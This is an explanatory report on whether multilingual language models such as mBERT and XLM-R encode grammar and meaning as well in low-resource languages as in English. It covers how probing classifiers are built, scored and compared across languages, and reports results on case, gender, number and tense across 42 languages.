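# Do multilingual language models encode grammar and meaning as well in low-resource languages as in English?

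## Multilingual models, low-resource languages and what it means to encode a property

A multilingual language model is a neural network trained on text from many languages, from a dozen in some models to two hundred in others. English supplies the largest share of the text and a few other languages supply most of the rest, while languages such as Assamese or Xhosa contribute very little. To find out what a model has learned about the grammar and meaning of each language, researchers often examine the numbers it computes before producing its output. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of a sentence from those numbers, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. Then they compare how well this works in Telugu or Swahili with how well it works in English.

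### One network, many languages

Pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, needs only raw text. The model predicts a missing part of a passage, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern its computations, to make the right answer more probable next time. A masked model predicts words hidden in a sentence ("The salesman ___ the tomatoes") from the text on both sides. A next-word model predicts what follows a passage such as "The salesman prepared the". The text has no labels for nouns or tenses, so any grammar the model learns is a by-product of predicting text.

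Multilingual models process text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) describe how a tokenizer builds its vocabulary. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. As a result, common words stay whole while rarer ones are split into pieces. All languages use the same vocabulary, which doesn't record which language a token belongs to, so languages that share a script share tokens. Across the 42 languages in that study, mBERT's tokenizer split English words into the fewest pieces, 1.7 on average, and Belarusian words into the most, 2.6.

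Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, drawing on the tokens on both sides of it in a masked model and only on the earlier tokens in a next-word model. The smaller version of XLM-R, a masked model from Facebook AI, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Researchers can probe the vectors from any layer.

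All languages also pass through the same weights, so training on Hindi changes the computations that the model applies to Marathi and English, which can help or hurt. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) introduced XLM-R in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. They trained models of one size on more and more languages and tested them on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 languages to 15 improved accuracy, especially in low-resource languages. Adding more languages after that left less capacity for each, and overall accuracy fell from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. Enlarging the model reduced this loss.

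Nine models or model families recur in this research:

| Model | Maker | Pretraining task | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | Google | hidden words | 104 |
| XLM-R | Facebook AI | hidden words | 100 |
| mT5 | Google | hidden stretches of text, which it writes out | just over 100 |
| BLOOM | BigScience, a research collaboration | next word | 46 |
| MuRIL | Google | hidden words, partly in translated sentence pairs | 17 |
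| IndicBERT | AI4Bharat, an Indian research group | hidden words | 12 |
| Gemma 3 | Google | next word | over 140 |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | next word | 119 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | next word | 8 officially, more in the training text |

MuRIL and IndicBERT are regional models, trained on Indian languages and English. *IndicSentEval* (Aravapalli, Marreddy and colleagues, 2024) compares them with seven "universal" models, meaning those trained on about 100 languages from around the world. It counts BLOOM as universal, although *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) lists BLOOM as covering only 46 languages.

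Gemma, Qwen and Llama are newer and mostly larger, and they come in pairs of a base model, trained only on raw text, and a post-trained version, trained further to follow instructions. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested such pairs, including the later versions Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

### What counts as low-resource

Researchers use "low-resource" loosely. Massoud and Ahmadi searched the titles and abstracts of 80,314 papers on language processing and found that term or a similar one applied to 1,073 languages, with anywhere from a few hundred speakers to more than a billion. *The Zeno's Paradox of ‘Low-Resource’ Languages* (2024) traces the definitions in such papers to four concerns: money and history, human and digital resources, artifacts such as data and linguistic descriptions, and how much say speakers have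 in the technology built for them.

For probing, the relevant meaning of "low-resource" is having little digital text for training and few annotated datasets. A language can stop being low-resource, as *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) argues Arabic has.

Studies define "low-resource" differently. Chen and Jumelet sort languages into four tiers by their number of tokens in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Seven languages have more than 100 billion tokens, 36 have 10 million or fewer, and the other 58 fall into the two middle tiers. Kryvosheieva and Levy (2024), in *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, count Hindi as low-resource, together with Basque and Swahili. Yet XLM-R's training text contains more Hindi than Czech, and ten times as much Hindi as Basque. "Low-resource" results from two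 studies may therefore concern languages with quite different amounts of training text.

Even the lowest-resource languages in most of these studies have more resources than most of the world's languages. Massoud and Ahmadi scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the text collections, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and translated texts available for them. Of these, 73.6% scored below 10 and 2.4% above 50. Only 210 appeared in any of the nine benchmarks they checked. Training a probe requires annotated sentences, so how well models encode most languages is currently unknown.

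XLM-R's training text contains 300.8 GiB of English (a GiB is about a billion bytes), 20.2 of Hindi, 4.7 of Telugu, 1.6 of Swahili, 0.6 of Oriya and 0.1 of Assamese. That is about 15 times as much English as Hindi and some 3,000 times as much English as Assamese, even though the team used one crawl of the web for English and twelve for each of the other languages. Counting in bytes also overstates the amount of text in the Indian languages relative to English, because the standard encoding uses three bytes for a Hindi or Telugu character and one for an English letter.

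As a second correction, the team sampled text from each language during training in proportion to n to the power 0.3, where n is the number of sentences available. A power of 1 would keep the raw proportions, and a power of 0 would sample every language equally. If sentence counts are proportional to the sizes above, English is sampled about 11 times as often as Assamese, rather than 3,000 times. But the extra Assamese samples come from the same 0.1 GiB of text, so they add no new words or constructions.

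### Surface, grammatical and semantic properties

Take the English sentence "The salesman prepared the tomatoes" and its Basque counterpart, *Saltzaileak tomateak prestatu zituen*, which Kryvosheieva and Levy gloss word by word:

| Basque word | Meaning | Grammar marked on the word |
|---|---|---|
| *Saltzaileak* | the salesman | singular; ergative case, for whoever acts on something |
| *tomateak* | the tomatoes | plural; absolutive case, here for the thing acted on |
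| *prestatu* | prepare | completed action |
| *zituen* | (auxiliary verb) | past tense; singular subject; plural object |

A surface property can be identified without grammatical analysis. The English sentence has five words and the Basque one has four, and a program can count them without any information about either language.

Some grammatical properties are morphosyntactic features, which are categories marked on words, such as case, gender, number, person and tense. Others concern how words fit together, such as whether they are in a grammatical order or how deeply phrases nest, which linguists measure as the depth of the sentence's tree. A common test of word order is to swap two adjacent words ("The salesman the prepared tomatoes") and check whether a probe can tell the altered sentences from the intact ones.

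The Basque sentence carries far more of the first sort. Its auxiliary agrees with both the subject and the object, so *zituen* would become *zuen* if the salesman prepared only one tomato. English "prepared" stays the same whatever its subject or object. Basque endings can also be ambiguous. Here *-ak* marks a singular subject on the first word and a plural object on the second, and only the rest of the sentence shows which is meant.

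Semantic properties are properties of meaning, such as whether an event lies in the past, what was prepared (the tomatoes, not the salesman), whether a claim is true, or whether the writer approves. Some benchmarks use the label more loosely. In *What you can cram into a single vector*, which introduced the most influential set of sentence-probing tasks, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) classed the tense of the main verb and the number of its subject and object as semantic. They reasoned that a model which treats words as unanalysed units has to rely on what the sentence describes, but conceded that the boundary with syntax is "somewhat arbitrary". Aravapalli and colleagues also classed the gender, number and person of the verb as semantic. A high "semantic" score on these tasks is therefore mostly evidence about agreement and inflection.

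### Reading a property, using it and stating it

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property, such as tense, from a model's vectors. To build one for tense, a researcher collects sentences whose target verb is labeled "past" or "present", such as "I read your letter yesterday", an example from Acs and colleagues. The researcher runs the sentences through the model with its weights frozen, saves the verb's vector at one layer, and trains the classifier on most of these vectors. The simplest common kind, logistic regression, multiplies each number in the vector by its own weight, adds up the products and a constant, and turns the total *s* into a probability of "past", 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The probe's accuracy is the share of the remaining sentences that it labels correctly.

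"Read" is spelled the same in the present and past tenses, and "yesterday", the word that shows the tense, comes after it. A masked model's vector for "read" can reflect "yesterday", but a next-word model's cannot, because the model has not reached that word yet. For properties of a whole sentence, Aravapalli and colleagues average the vectors of all its tokens.

In this report, a model encodes a property if a probe can predict the property from the model's vectors better than suitable baselines can without them. One such baseline is to always guess the most common answer.

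A probe's success shows that the vectors contain a property, but it leaves open whether the model's predictions depend on that property, because the model and the probe are trained separately (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). In one experiment described there, researchers trained models on data in which every example had the same value for some linguistic property. The property was therefore useless for the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it from the vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that information may also be left over from earlier processing without any later computation using it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists sentence structure and facts about the world among the things that probes have recovered beyond what the next-token predictions contain. However, Belinkov also cites work in which properties that were easier to extract were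 associated with predictions consistent with them.

Evidence that a model uses a property has to come from its behaviour. Researchers can alter the vectors and see whether the predictions change, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the Basque sentence with *zituen* and the same sentence with *zuen*. A model that reliably assigns a higher probability to the version with *zituen* tracks the number of the object in some way, but this does not show that the difference depends on the pattern found by a probe.

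Stating which sentence is grammatical is a third ability. Chen and Jumelet tested it in 101 languages by showing models both sentences of a pair and asking which one was grammatical. The post-trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters gave the correct sentence the higher probability in 79% of pairs, averaged over languages, but picked it out when asked in only 57%, where guessing would give 50%. They call this the "inarticulate gap". As Hu and Levy argued in 2023, a wrong answer to the direct question doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the grammatical knowledge, because answering also requires following instructions. This argument is especially strong for low-resource languages, because post-training relies mainly on text in high-resource ones.

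### English as the yardstick

English became the standard of comparison largely because it had the necessary data and tools. In 2018, Conneau and colleagues published ten tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences from English-language books, and used an automatic English parser to produce grammatical labels where needed. Most sentence-probing studies that followed also used English, with some exceptions. Acs and colleagues trace the comparison of grammatical features across several languages back to 2015. But few languages have as much material as the English tasks. When Aravapalli and colleagues built a counterpart for six Indian languages, they had 374 Urdu sentences for the subject-number task.

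English is an awkward baseline because it has little inflection. Its nouns do not change between subject and object, and its verbs have no gender. Tasks designed around English therefore leave out much of what other languages mark. In the Hindi for "The bull eats their carrot", the verb takes a masculine ending to match the bull. Verbs in Indian languages can also mark respect, so the verb-person task in *IndicSentEval* has seven possible answers, three of them honorific. Hungarian nouns have 18 cases in the data of Acs and colleagues. Features like these often have no English score for comparison, and where the same task exists in English and another language, the English version may test something easier or different.

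Switching from English to another language also changes several things. XLM-R's training data contains 64 times as much English as Telugu by size. Telugu words carry more grammatical information, and there are fewer Telugu test sentences, which come from a different source. Any of these differences could cause a gap between the two scores.

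## How a probe is scored and when scores from two languages can be compared

To tell whether a gap between two languages' scores comes from the model or the tests, readers need to know how researchers obtained each score and what a classifier could have scored without the model.

### From sentences to a score

Acs and colleagues probed grammatical features of single words in 42 languages, taking most of their sentences from Universal Dependencies, a public collection of grammatically annotated text. For each task, such as predicting the tense of English verbs, they used 2,000 sentences to train the probe, 200 to tune it and 200 to test it. No target word appears in more than one of the three sets, so the probe can't score well by memorizing the labels of its training words.

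The model produces a vector for every token at every layer, but the probe needs a single vector, so the researcher has to choose one or combine several. When the tokenizer splits a target word into pieces, researchers usually use the vector of one piece to represent the whole word. Acs and colleagues tried the first and the last piece, and the last worked better in 98% of their tasks. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, used the first piece for six African languages, but noted that a different choice could change the results, especially in languages whose words split into many pieces. To probe for a property of a whole sentence, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, used the last token's vector instead of an average, because in a model that predicts the next word, only the last token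 can draw on the whole sentence.

Researchers also have to decide which layer to use. Acs and colleagues let the probe learn a mix:

h = w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂

x₀ is the token's vector before the first layer, x₁ to x₁₂ are its vectors after each of the 12 layers, and the 13 weights w are trained together with the probe. On average this mix beat the lowest layers by about 10 percentage points and roughly equalled the upper ones. Other researchers train a separate probe on each layer and report the best score. If they pick the best layer by its test score, luck tends to inflate the result, especially when the test set is small.

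The simplest probe is the logistic regression described in the previous section. Training looks for the weights θ that make this loss as small as possible:

J(θ) = −(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (λ/2n) ‖θ‖²

The sum runs over the n training examples. For tense, y is 1 if the correct label is "past" and 0 if it is "present", and p is the probe's probability for "past". A past-tense verb adds 0.11 to the sum if p is 0.9 and 2.30 if p is 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most. The last term grows with the squares of the weights, and the researcher sets its strength, λ. This term matters most when data are scarce. If there are fewer training examples than numbers in the vector, a logistic regression can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random, so only accuracy on new sentences is informative.

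A small neural probe adds a hidden layer between the vector and the answer:

probabilities = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, g replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. Acs and colleagues used a version with 50 hidden units and about 40,000 weights. They trained each probe ten times from different random starting points and averaged the scores.

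### Baselines

Over the 247 tasks in that study, probes on XLM-R averaged 91.8% accuracy, about 50 points more than the 41.0% from always guessing the most common label. Much of that margin doesn't depend on pretraining. Acs and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch that reads each sentence letter by letter and sees only the 2,000 training sentences. It averaged 85.0%, because endings such as English "-ed" reveal a great deal on their own. XLM-R's margin over this baseline is 6.8 points.

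Another common baseline is an untrained model, which has the same structure as the real one but random weights. The untrained XLM-R scored 70.1%, or 74.7% when it kept its trained token vectors and only its layers were random. Such a network has learned no grammar, but it gives a token a similar vector each time, so a probe can still tell tokens apart and link them to labels. Shuffling the words of the sentence hardly changed these scores. Acs and colleagues concluded that untrained models mainly pass on word identity, so they used the letter-by-letter network as their main baseline.

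Belinkov also recommends an upper bound, such as human performance or the accuracy of a system built for the task. For the 42 languages, Acs and colleagues ran Stanza, a standard grammatical tagger. It averaged 91.4% across all the tasks except the Albanian ones, which it doesn't support. XLM-R, at 91.8%, is therefore about as good as a dedicated tool, which readers couldn't tell from its distance to 100%.

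### Random labels and selectivity

A flexible probe may learn a task itself instead of finding the answer in the vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might be a preposition wherever it occurs, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. A probe can learn them only by memorising words one at a time. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. They tested English part-of-speech tags on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

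| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real tags, but the large neural one could have reached its score largely by memorising. Selectivity can also reverse a ranking. A linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, which would help a probe predict the tags even if that layer doesn't represent grammar better. The choice of probe doesn't always matter this much. In the 42-language study, linear and neural probes differed by less than a quarter of a point on average.

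The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents selectivity as the remedy for overly powerful probes, but the measure has weaknesses. Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to design them for whole sentences. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a good score on random labels always comes from the probe itself. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. It would rank as the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

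Selectivity is also hard to compare across languages. Aduah and Meyer built a control task for part-of-speech tags in six African languages. On the larger version of XLM-R, selectivity was 38.2 in isiXhosa, 20.0 in Luganda, 19.6 in Naija Pidgin, 19.1 in Swahili, 14.5 in Hausa and 3.3 in Igbo. They attribute Igbo's low score to the scarcity of related languages in the models' training text, and earlier taggers had also done worst on Igbo. But Swahili, Luganda and Naija Pidgin have almost the same selectivity, even though only Swahili, of the three, was in XLM-R's training text.

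Part of the spread may come from the control task. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can learn a random label only for words that occur in its training data. isiXhosa packs many grammatical elements into one long word, so more of its test words are likely to be missing from the training data. That lowers the score on random labels and raises selectivity, whatever the model encodes.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They define probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the label. Every probe gives an underestimate, so the best-performing one, however complex, comes closest to the truth. To put the estimate in context they subtract a control:

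gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

T is the label, R is the vector, and c removes the context from the vector, leaving only the word's identity. The gain is what the model adds by using the rest of the sentence. The paper tests multilingual BERT on English and ten other languages, including Basque, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu. For parts of speech, the gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages. For the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject and verb, it was positive in all eleven but at most 12%. The paper concludes that most words have the same part of speech wherever they occur, which makes tagging a weak test of what a model encodes.

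The vectors a model computes from a sentence provably cannot contain more information about a label than the sentence itself. Probing therefore can't show that the model has added information, only that it has made some of the sentence's information easier to extract.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures ease of extraction directly by counting the bits needed to communicate the labels. In its setup, Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. With 45 possible tags and no other knowledge, each label takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, the label takes only −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits when p is 0.9. But getting the probe to Bob also takes bits.

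In the "online" version, Alice and Bob never send the probe. Alice sends a first small block of labels at full price. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(labels of the next block | their vectors)

K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, and the sum runs over the later blocks, using the most recent probe for each. If the vectors mark the property clearly, a probe can learn it from a few examples, and the later blocks take few bits to encode. A second version, the "variational" code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes these two methods as the standard ones.

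On ELMo's first layer, a large neural probe scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the online code took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On the token vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code was still much longer (302 kilobits against 173). Across ten probe designs, accuracy on these token vectors was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was always shorter for the real ones. The gap between trained and untrained models is also wider in description length than in accuracy. On another set of English part-of-speech data, the trained model scored 97.8% with a code of 192 kilobits, and the untrained model scored 95.7% with a code of 294 kilobits.

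The total number of bits can't be compared between two languages, because it grows with the number of examples and possible labels. Voita and Titov therefore also report compression, which is the length of a code that spends the same number of bits on every label, divided by the length achieved. Compression is still higher for unbalanced data. If 80% of the examples share one of two labels, knowing this is enough to send each label in 0.72 bits on average instead of 1, without using any vectors. Small datasets are also a problem, because Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, which would be two sentences out of 2,000. Their experiments establish the method's advantages only for English, with hundreds of thousands of labelled words.

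### What differs between two languages

Suppose probes for the same property, which has two possible labels, score 0.90 in English and 0.85 in language B. The best baseline scores 0.60 in English but 0.80 in B, where one label is much more common than the other.

| | English | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Baseline accuracy | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Gain over the baseline | 0.30 | 0.05 |
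| Largest possible gain | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Share of the possible gain | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The raw scores are 0.05 apart, but the English probe removes three quarters of the baseline's errors and the probe for B only one quarter. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses the same measure under the name "probe error reduction", calculated as 1 minus the ratio of the probe's error to the error on a control task. For B this gives 1 − 0.15/0.20 = 0.25. The measure assumes that a perfect score is possible. It is also unstable when the baseline is already high, because a small change in accuracy then causes a large change in the share of errors removed.

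Class balance varies between languages even in carefully built data. Acs and colleagues allowed the most common label to be up to three times as frequent as the rarest, so always guessing the most common label in a two-way task can score from 50% to 75%. The number of labels also varies, from two in most tasks to 18 for Hungarian noun case.

The number of examples affects both the probe and the reliability of its score. Acs and colleagues found that accuracy falls when the probe has fewer than 2,000 training sentences, so a language with a smaller training set scores lower even if the model encodes it equally well. Requiring more sentences would have excluded languages with little annotated text. One task in the Indian-language benchmark has 374 Urdu sentences, fewer than the 768 numbers in a vector from the smaller XLM-R, so a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of the sentences.

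Small test sets make probe scores noisy. With 200 test sentences, the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy of 0.85 reaches about 0.05 either way. For language B above, that puts the share of the possible gain anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, report that probing datasets range from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000. They suggest measuring the difference between two probes in a small pilot study, then using it to estimate how much data a reliable comparison needs. Their statistical test compares both probes on the same test sentences. Two languages rarely have the same test sentences, so detecting an equally small difference between them requires larger test sets.

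Differences in annotation also make scores harder to compare across languages. Acs and colleagues dropped Korean because its largest collections use a different set of labels, and Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese because they had too little data with grammatical labels. Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian lack grammatical gender, and Estonian is the only one of the 42 languages with a task for the tense of adjectives. The dataset has 13 tasks for Russian and 2 for English, so an average over all of a language's tasks measures something different in each. Tasks with the same name can also differ. The Finnish case task, for example, leaves out three of the language's 15 cases because they are too rare.

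Translation avoids some of these problems, since every language gets the same items. Li and colleagues used Google Translate to translate statements such as "The city of Lyon is in France", and the prompt around them, into 15 other languages. They acknowledge that this may add noise. A mistranslated statement keeps its English label, which may then be wrong. If a tenth of the labels were wrong, even a perfect probe would score only about 0.90. Translation is probably worse in low-resource languages, which would lower their scores for reasons unrelated to the model being probed.

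Some of the resulting scores are hard to interpret. On the true-or-false task, the smallest model scored 0.41 in Hindi and 0.33 in Burmese, where guessing should give about 0.5. With some 300 test statements, chance alone can't explain 0.33. Memorisation could produce such scores if the data contain both a true and a false statement about the same city, because a probe that has memorised "Lyon" with one label will get the other statement wrong. Li and colleagues report no baseline that would show whether this happened.

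### Corpus, topic and language as shortcuts

Text source can matter even more, because a probe may learn to recognise where a text comes from. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their essays. The 6,049 essays come from nine collections in seven languages (Arabic, Czech, English, Estonian, German, Italian and Portuguese) and are labelled from A1, for beginners, to C, for advanced learners. The study used five kinds of probe on vectors from seven models with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters. The baseline was a classifier that used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

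The researchers measured agreement with the official levels by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It weights each mistake by the square of its size, so an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. In the first experiment, the test essays came from the same nine collections as the training essays. In the second, the researchers trained the probes on eight collections and tested them on the ninth, holding out each collection in turn.

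| Test essays | Mean kappa of the probes | Lead over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| From collections used in training | 0.587 | 0.141 |
| From a new collection | 0.379 | 0.043 |

In the Italian collection, 775 of the 806 essays are at levels A2 or B1, while in one of the English collections 373 of 488 are at B2 or C. A probe that can recognise Italian can therefore guess the level fairly well without measuring proficiency. Essay topics also give clues to the level, because exams set different questions at different levels.

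The drop has other possible causes. Leaving out the Czech collection also leaves out all the Czech text, so the probe is tested on a new language as well as a new source. The collections also assign proficiency levels differently. One averages three raters' judgements, and another bases the level on the course a student attended. Proficiency is also vaguer than case or number, and the drop could be smaller for those. Still, the experiment shows that a probe can do much better on a random split of one collection than on new text. Probes are usually tested on such splits, including in low-resource languages, which often have no second annotated collection.

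Control tasks can help here if they target the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for a different shortcut, in which a probe could succeed by using a vector's position in the chain of reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position, so that only position helps predict the label. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control. A multilingual study could similarly shuffle labels within each language or collection, and count only the probe's improvement over that control.

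### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of probe scores between two languages is more trustworthy the more of these it has:

- the same property in both languages, with the same set of labels and the same annotation rules
- equal numbers of training examples, similar class balance, and the same way of choosing the vector, layer and probe
- baselines for each language separately, including the commonest label and a classifier that sees only the text, with results given as gains over the stronger one
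- test sentences by speakers of each language, or translations that speakers have checked
- a test on text from a source that the probe did not see in training
- enough test sentences for the difference between the languages to exceed the sampling error

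## Case, gender, number and tense at the level of the word

The comparison by Acs and colleagues meets more of these conditions than most comparisons that span many languages. Every task has the same number of examples, the same kind of probe and a baseline trained only on the task's language. Each of the 247 tasks covers one feature of one part of speech in one language, such as the case of Finnish nouns. Together they cover four features (case, gender, number and tense) and four parts of speech (adjectives, common nouns, proper nouns and verbs).

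### From a sentence to a prediction

Judit Ács, first author of the 42-language study, illustrates the method in *Morphology in the Age of Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) with the sentence "You have patience". The task is to predict whether "patience" is singular or plural. mBERT's tokenizer splits the word into "pati" and "ence". The probe mixes the vectors of the last piece, "ence", from all layers and outputs a probability for "singular" and another for "plural". The treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated sentences, labels the word singular, so the probe is correct if it gives "singular" the higher probability.

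Because "patience" is not among the training targets, the probe has to rely on patterns that carry over from other words. The form of a word is often enough to identify its features. Only 6.5% of the words in the treebanks have more than one possible analysis for the four features, though this probably understates the ambiguity, because a word that occurs once can have only one analysis.

### Results by feature

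Across all tasks, probes averaged 91.8% on XLM-R and 90.4% on mBERT, while the letter-by-letter network averaged 85.0%. Acs and colleagues also trained probes on fastText, which builds a vector for each word from its letter sequences and ignores the rest of the sentence, and these scored 83.3%. An untrained mBERT scored 67.0%, even lower than the untrained XLM-R. The letter network beat at least one of the pretrained models in only 8 tasks, and never by much.

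The averages for each feature run over all the languages that have the task. The last column is Stanza, the grammatical tagger.

| Feature | Part of speech | mBERT | XLM-R | Letter network | Tagger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case | adjective | 87.6 | 90.5 | 77.9 | 93.3 |
| Case | noun | 88.8 | 91.4 | 78.9 | 90.6 |
| Case | proper noun | 87.5 | 89.3 | 78.8 | 89.1 |
| Case | verb | 88.5 | 90.9 | 80.3 | 90.1 |
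| Gender | adjective | 87.6 | 86.3 | 83.4 | 91.9 |
| Gender | noun | 87.2 | 88.6 | 78.9 | 90.0 |
| Gender | proper noun | 75.6 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 70.4 |
| Gender | verb | 88.0 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 86.7 |
| Number | adjective | 96.4 | 97.1 | 91.7 | 96.3 |
| Number | noun | 93.5 | 95.1 | 88.9 | 94.2 |
| Number | proper noun | 89.2 | 90.1 | 81.2 | 78.7 |
| Number | verb | 95.8 | 97.0 | 95.1 | 95.7 |
| Tense | adjective (Estonian only) | 98.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
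| Tense | verb | 91.7 | 94.1 | 90.7 | 91.1 |

Pretraining helps most with case, where XLM-R is 10 to 13 points ahead of the letter network, and with the gender of names. It helps least with verbs. A verb's ending usually shows its gender and number, so 2,000 sentences are enough to learn the pattern from scratch.

The advantage is particularly large for case and gender in Slavic languages. These have three genders and six to eight cases, and one ending often marks several of them. Acs and colleagues suggest that 2,000 examples are too few to learn such a system, whereas the pretrained models could learn it from large amounts of text. The models were also trained on ten or more Slavic languages, so a smaller one such as Belarusian may have benefited from the related languages.

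XLM-R and mBERT performed about equally on most Germanic and Romance tasks, but XLM-R did better on most Semitic, Slavic and Uralic ones. Acs and colleagues attribute the difference to XLM-R's vocabulary, which is twice the size of mBERT's and so can hold more word pieces specific to each language.

### The hardest tasks

The ten tasks with the lowest average scores across the two models include some from languages with little text and some from languages with a lot. The last column gives the share of the letter network's errors that XLM-R removes.

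| Task | XLM-R | Letter network | Tagger | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic proper nouns, gender | 64.7 | 53.7 | 59.2 | 24% |
| German proper nouns, case | 68.8 | 64.6 | 71.5 | 12% |
| Icelandic adjectives, gender | 70.4 | 64.7 | 82.1 | 16% |
| Arabic adjectives, case | 72.2 | 64.2 | 81.6 | 22% |
| German proper nouns, gender | 69.1 | 53.5 | 78.6 | 34% |
| Albanian nouns, case | 71.8 | 67.8 | not supported | 12% |
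| Latin adjectives, case | 71.8 | 63.0 | 81.0 | 24% |
| Irish nouns, gender | 72.4 | 69.5 | 80.0 | 10% |
| Dutch proper nouns, gender | 74.8 | 62.9 | 65.0 | 32% |
| Hindi proper nouns, gender | 75.2 | 60.9 | 68.0 | 37% |

Scarce text is unlikely to be the main cause, since German, Dutch and Arabic account for four of the ten tasks. Half of the tasks concern names, and the form of a surname or company name often gives no clue to its gender. Universal Dependencies also labels every word of a multi-word name as a proper noun, so the target can be any part of it. For names in Icelandic, Dutch and Hindi, the tagger, which was built for this job, did worse than the probe on XLM-R. The task itself is probably difficult there, regardless of the amount of text.

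German case is hard because the article usually shows it, not the noun, and the same article can stand for several combinations of case and gender. For example, *der* is nominative for a masculine noun but dative or genitive for a feminine one. Names often have no article. Common nouns are also difficult, with XLM-R scoring 80.7% and mBERT 72.9%.

In four other tasks (Icelandic, Latin and Arabic adjectives, and Irish nouns) the tagger scored 80% to 82%, 8 to 12 points above XLM-R. The sentences must therefore contain more evidence than the probe found. XLM-R may encode these languages poorly because it saw little text in them, or the tagger may have done better because it learned from whole treebanks and the probe from 2,000 sentences. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because the gap is as wide in Arabic as in Latin, although Arabic has far more text.

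The grammar also makes these tasks hard. The Latin ending *-is* marks both the dative and the ablative plural of many adjectives. Arabic adjectives normally agree in case with the noun before them, but Acs and colleagues point to exceptions that are hard to learn from few examples. Ordinary Arabic writing also leaves out the short vowels that mark most case endings. Irish often shows a noun's gender only through a change to its first consonant after the article, as in *an bhean* ("the woman") compared with *an fear* ("the man").

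Irish is the best candidate for a real effect of scarcity, since XLM-R barely improves on a network that has never seen any other Irish text. But the improvement is 2.9 points, and with 200 test sentences the 95% confidence interval around a score of 72% is about 6 points either way. Albanian is similar, with a gain of 4.0 points and no tagger score to show what is achievable. Its nouns have the same form in the genitive and the dative, so ambiguity may explain part of the low score. Separating the effects of scarcity and ambiguity would require models pretrained on different amounts of the same language, which Acs and colleagues did not have.

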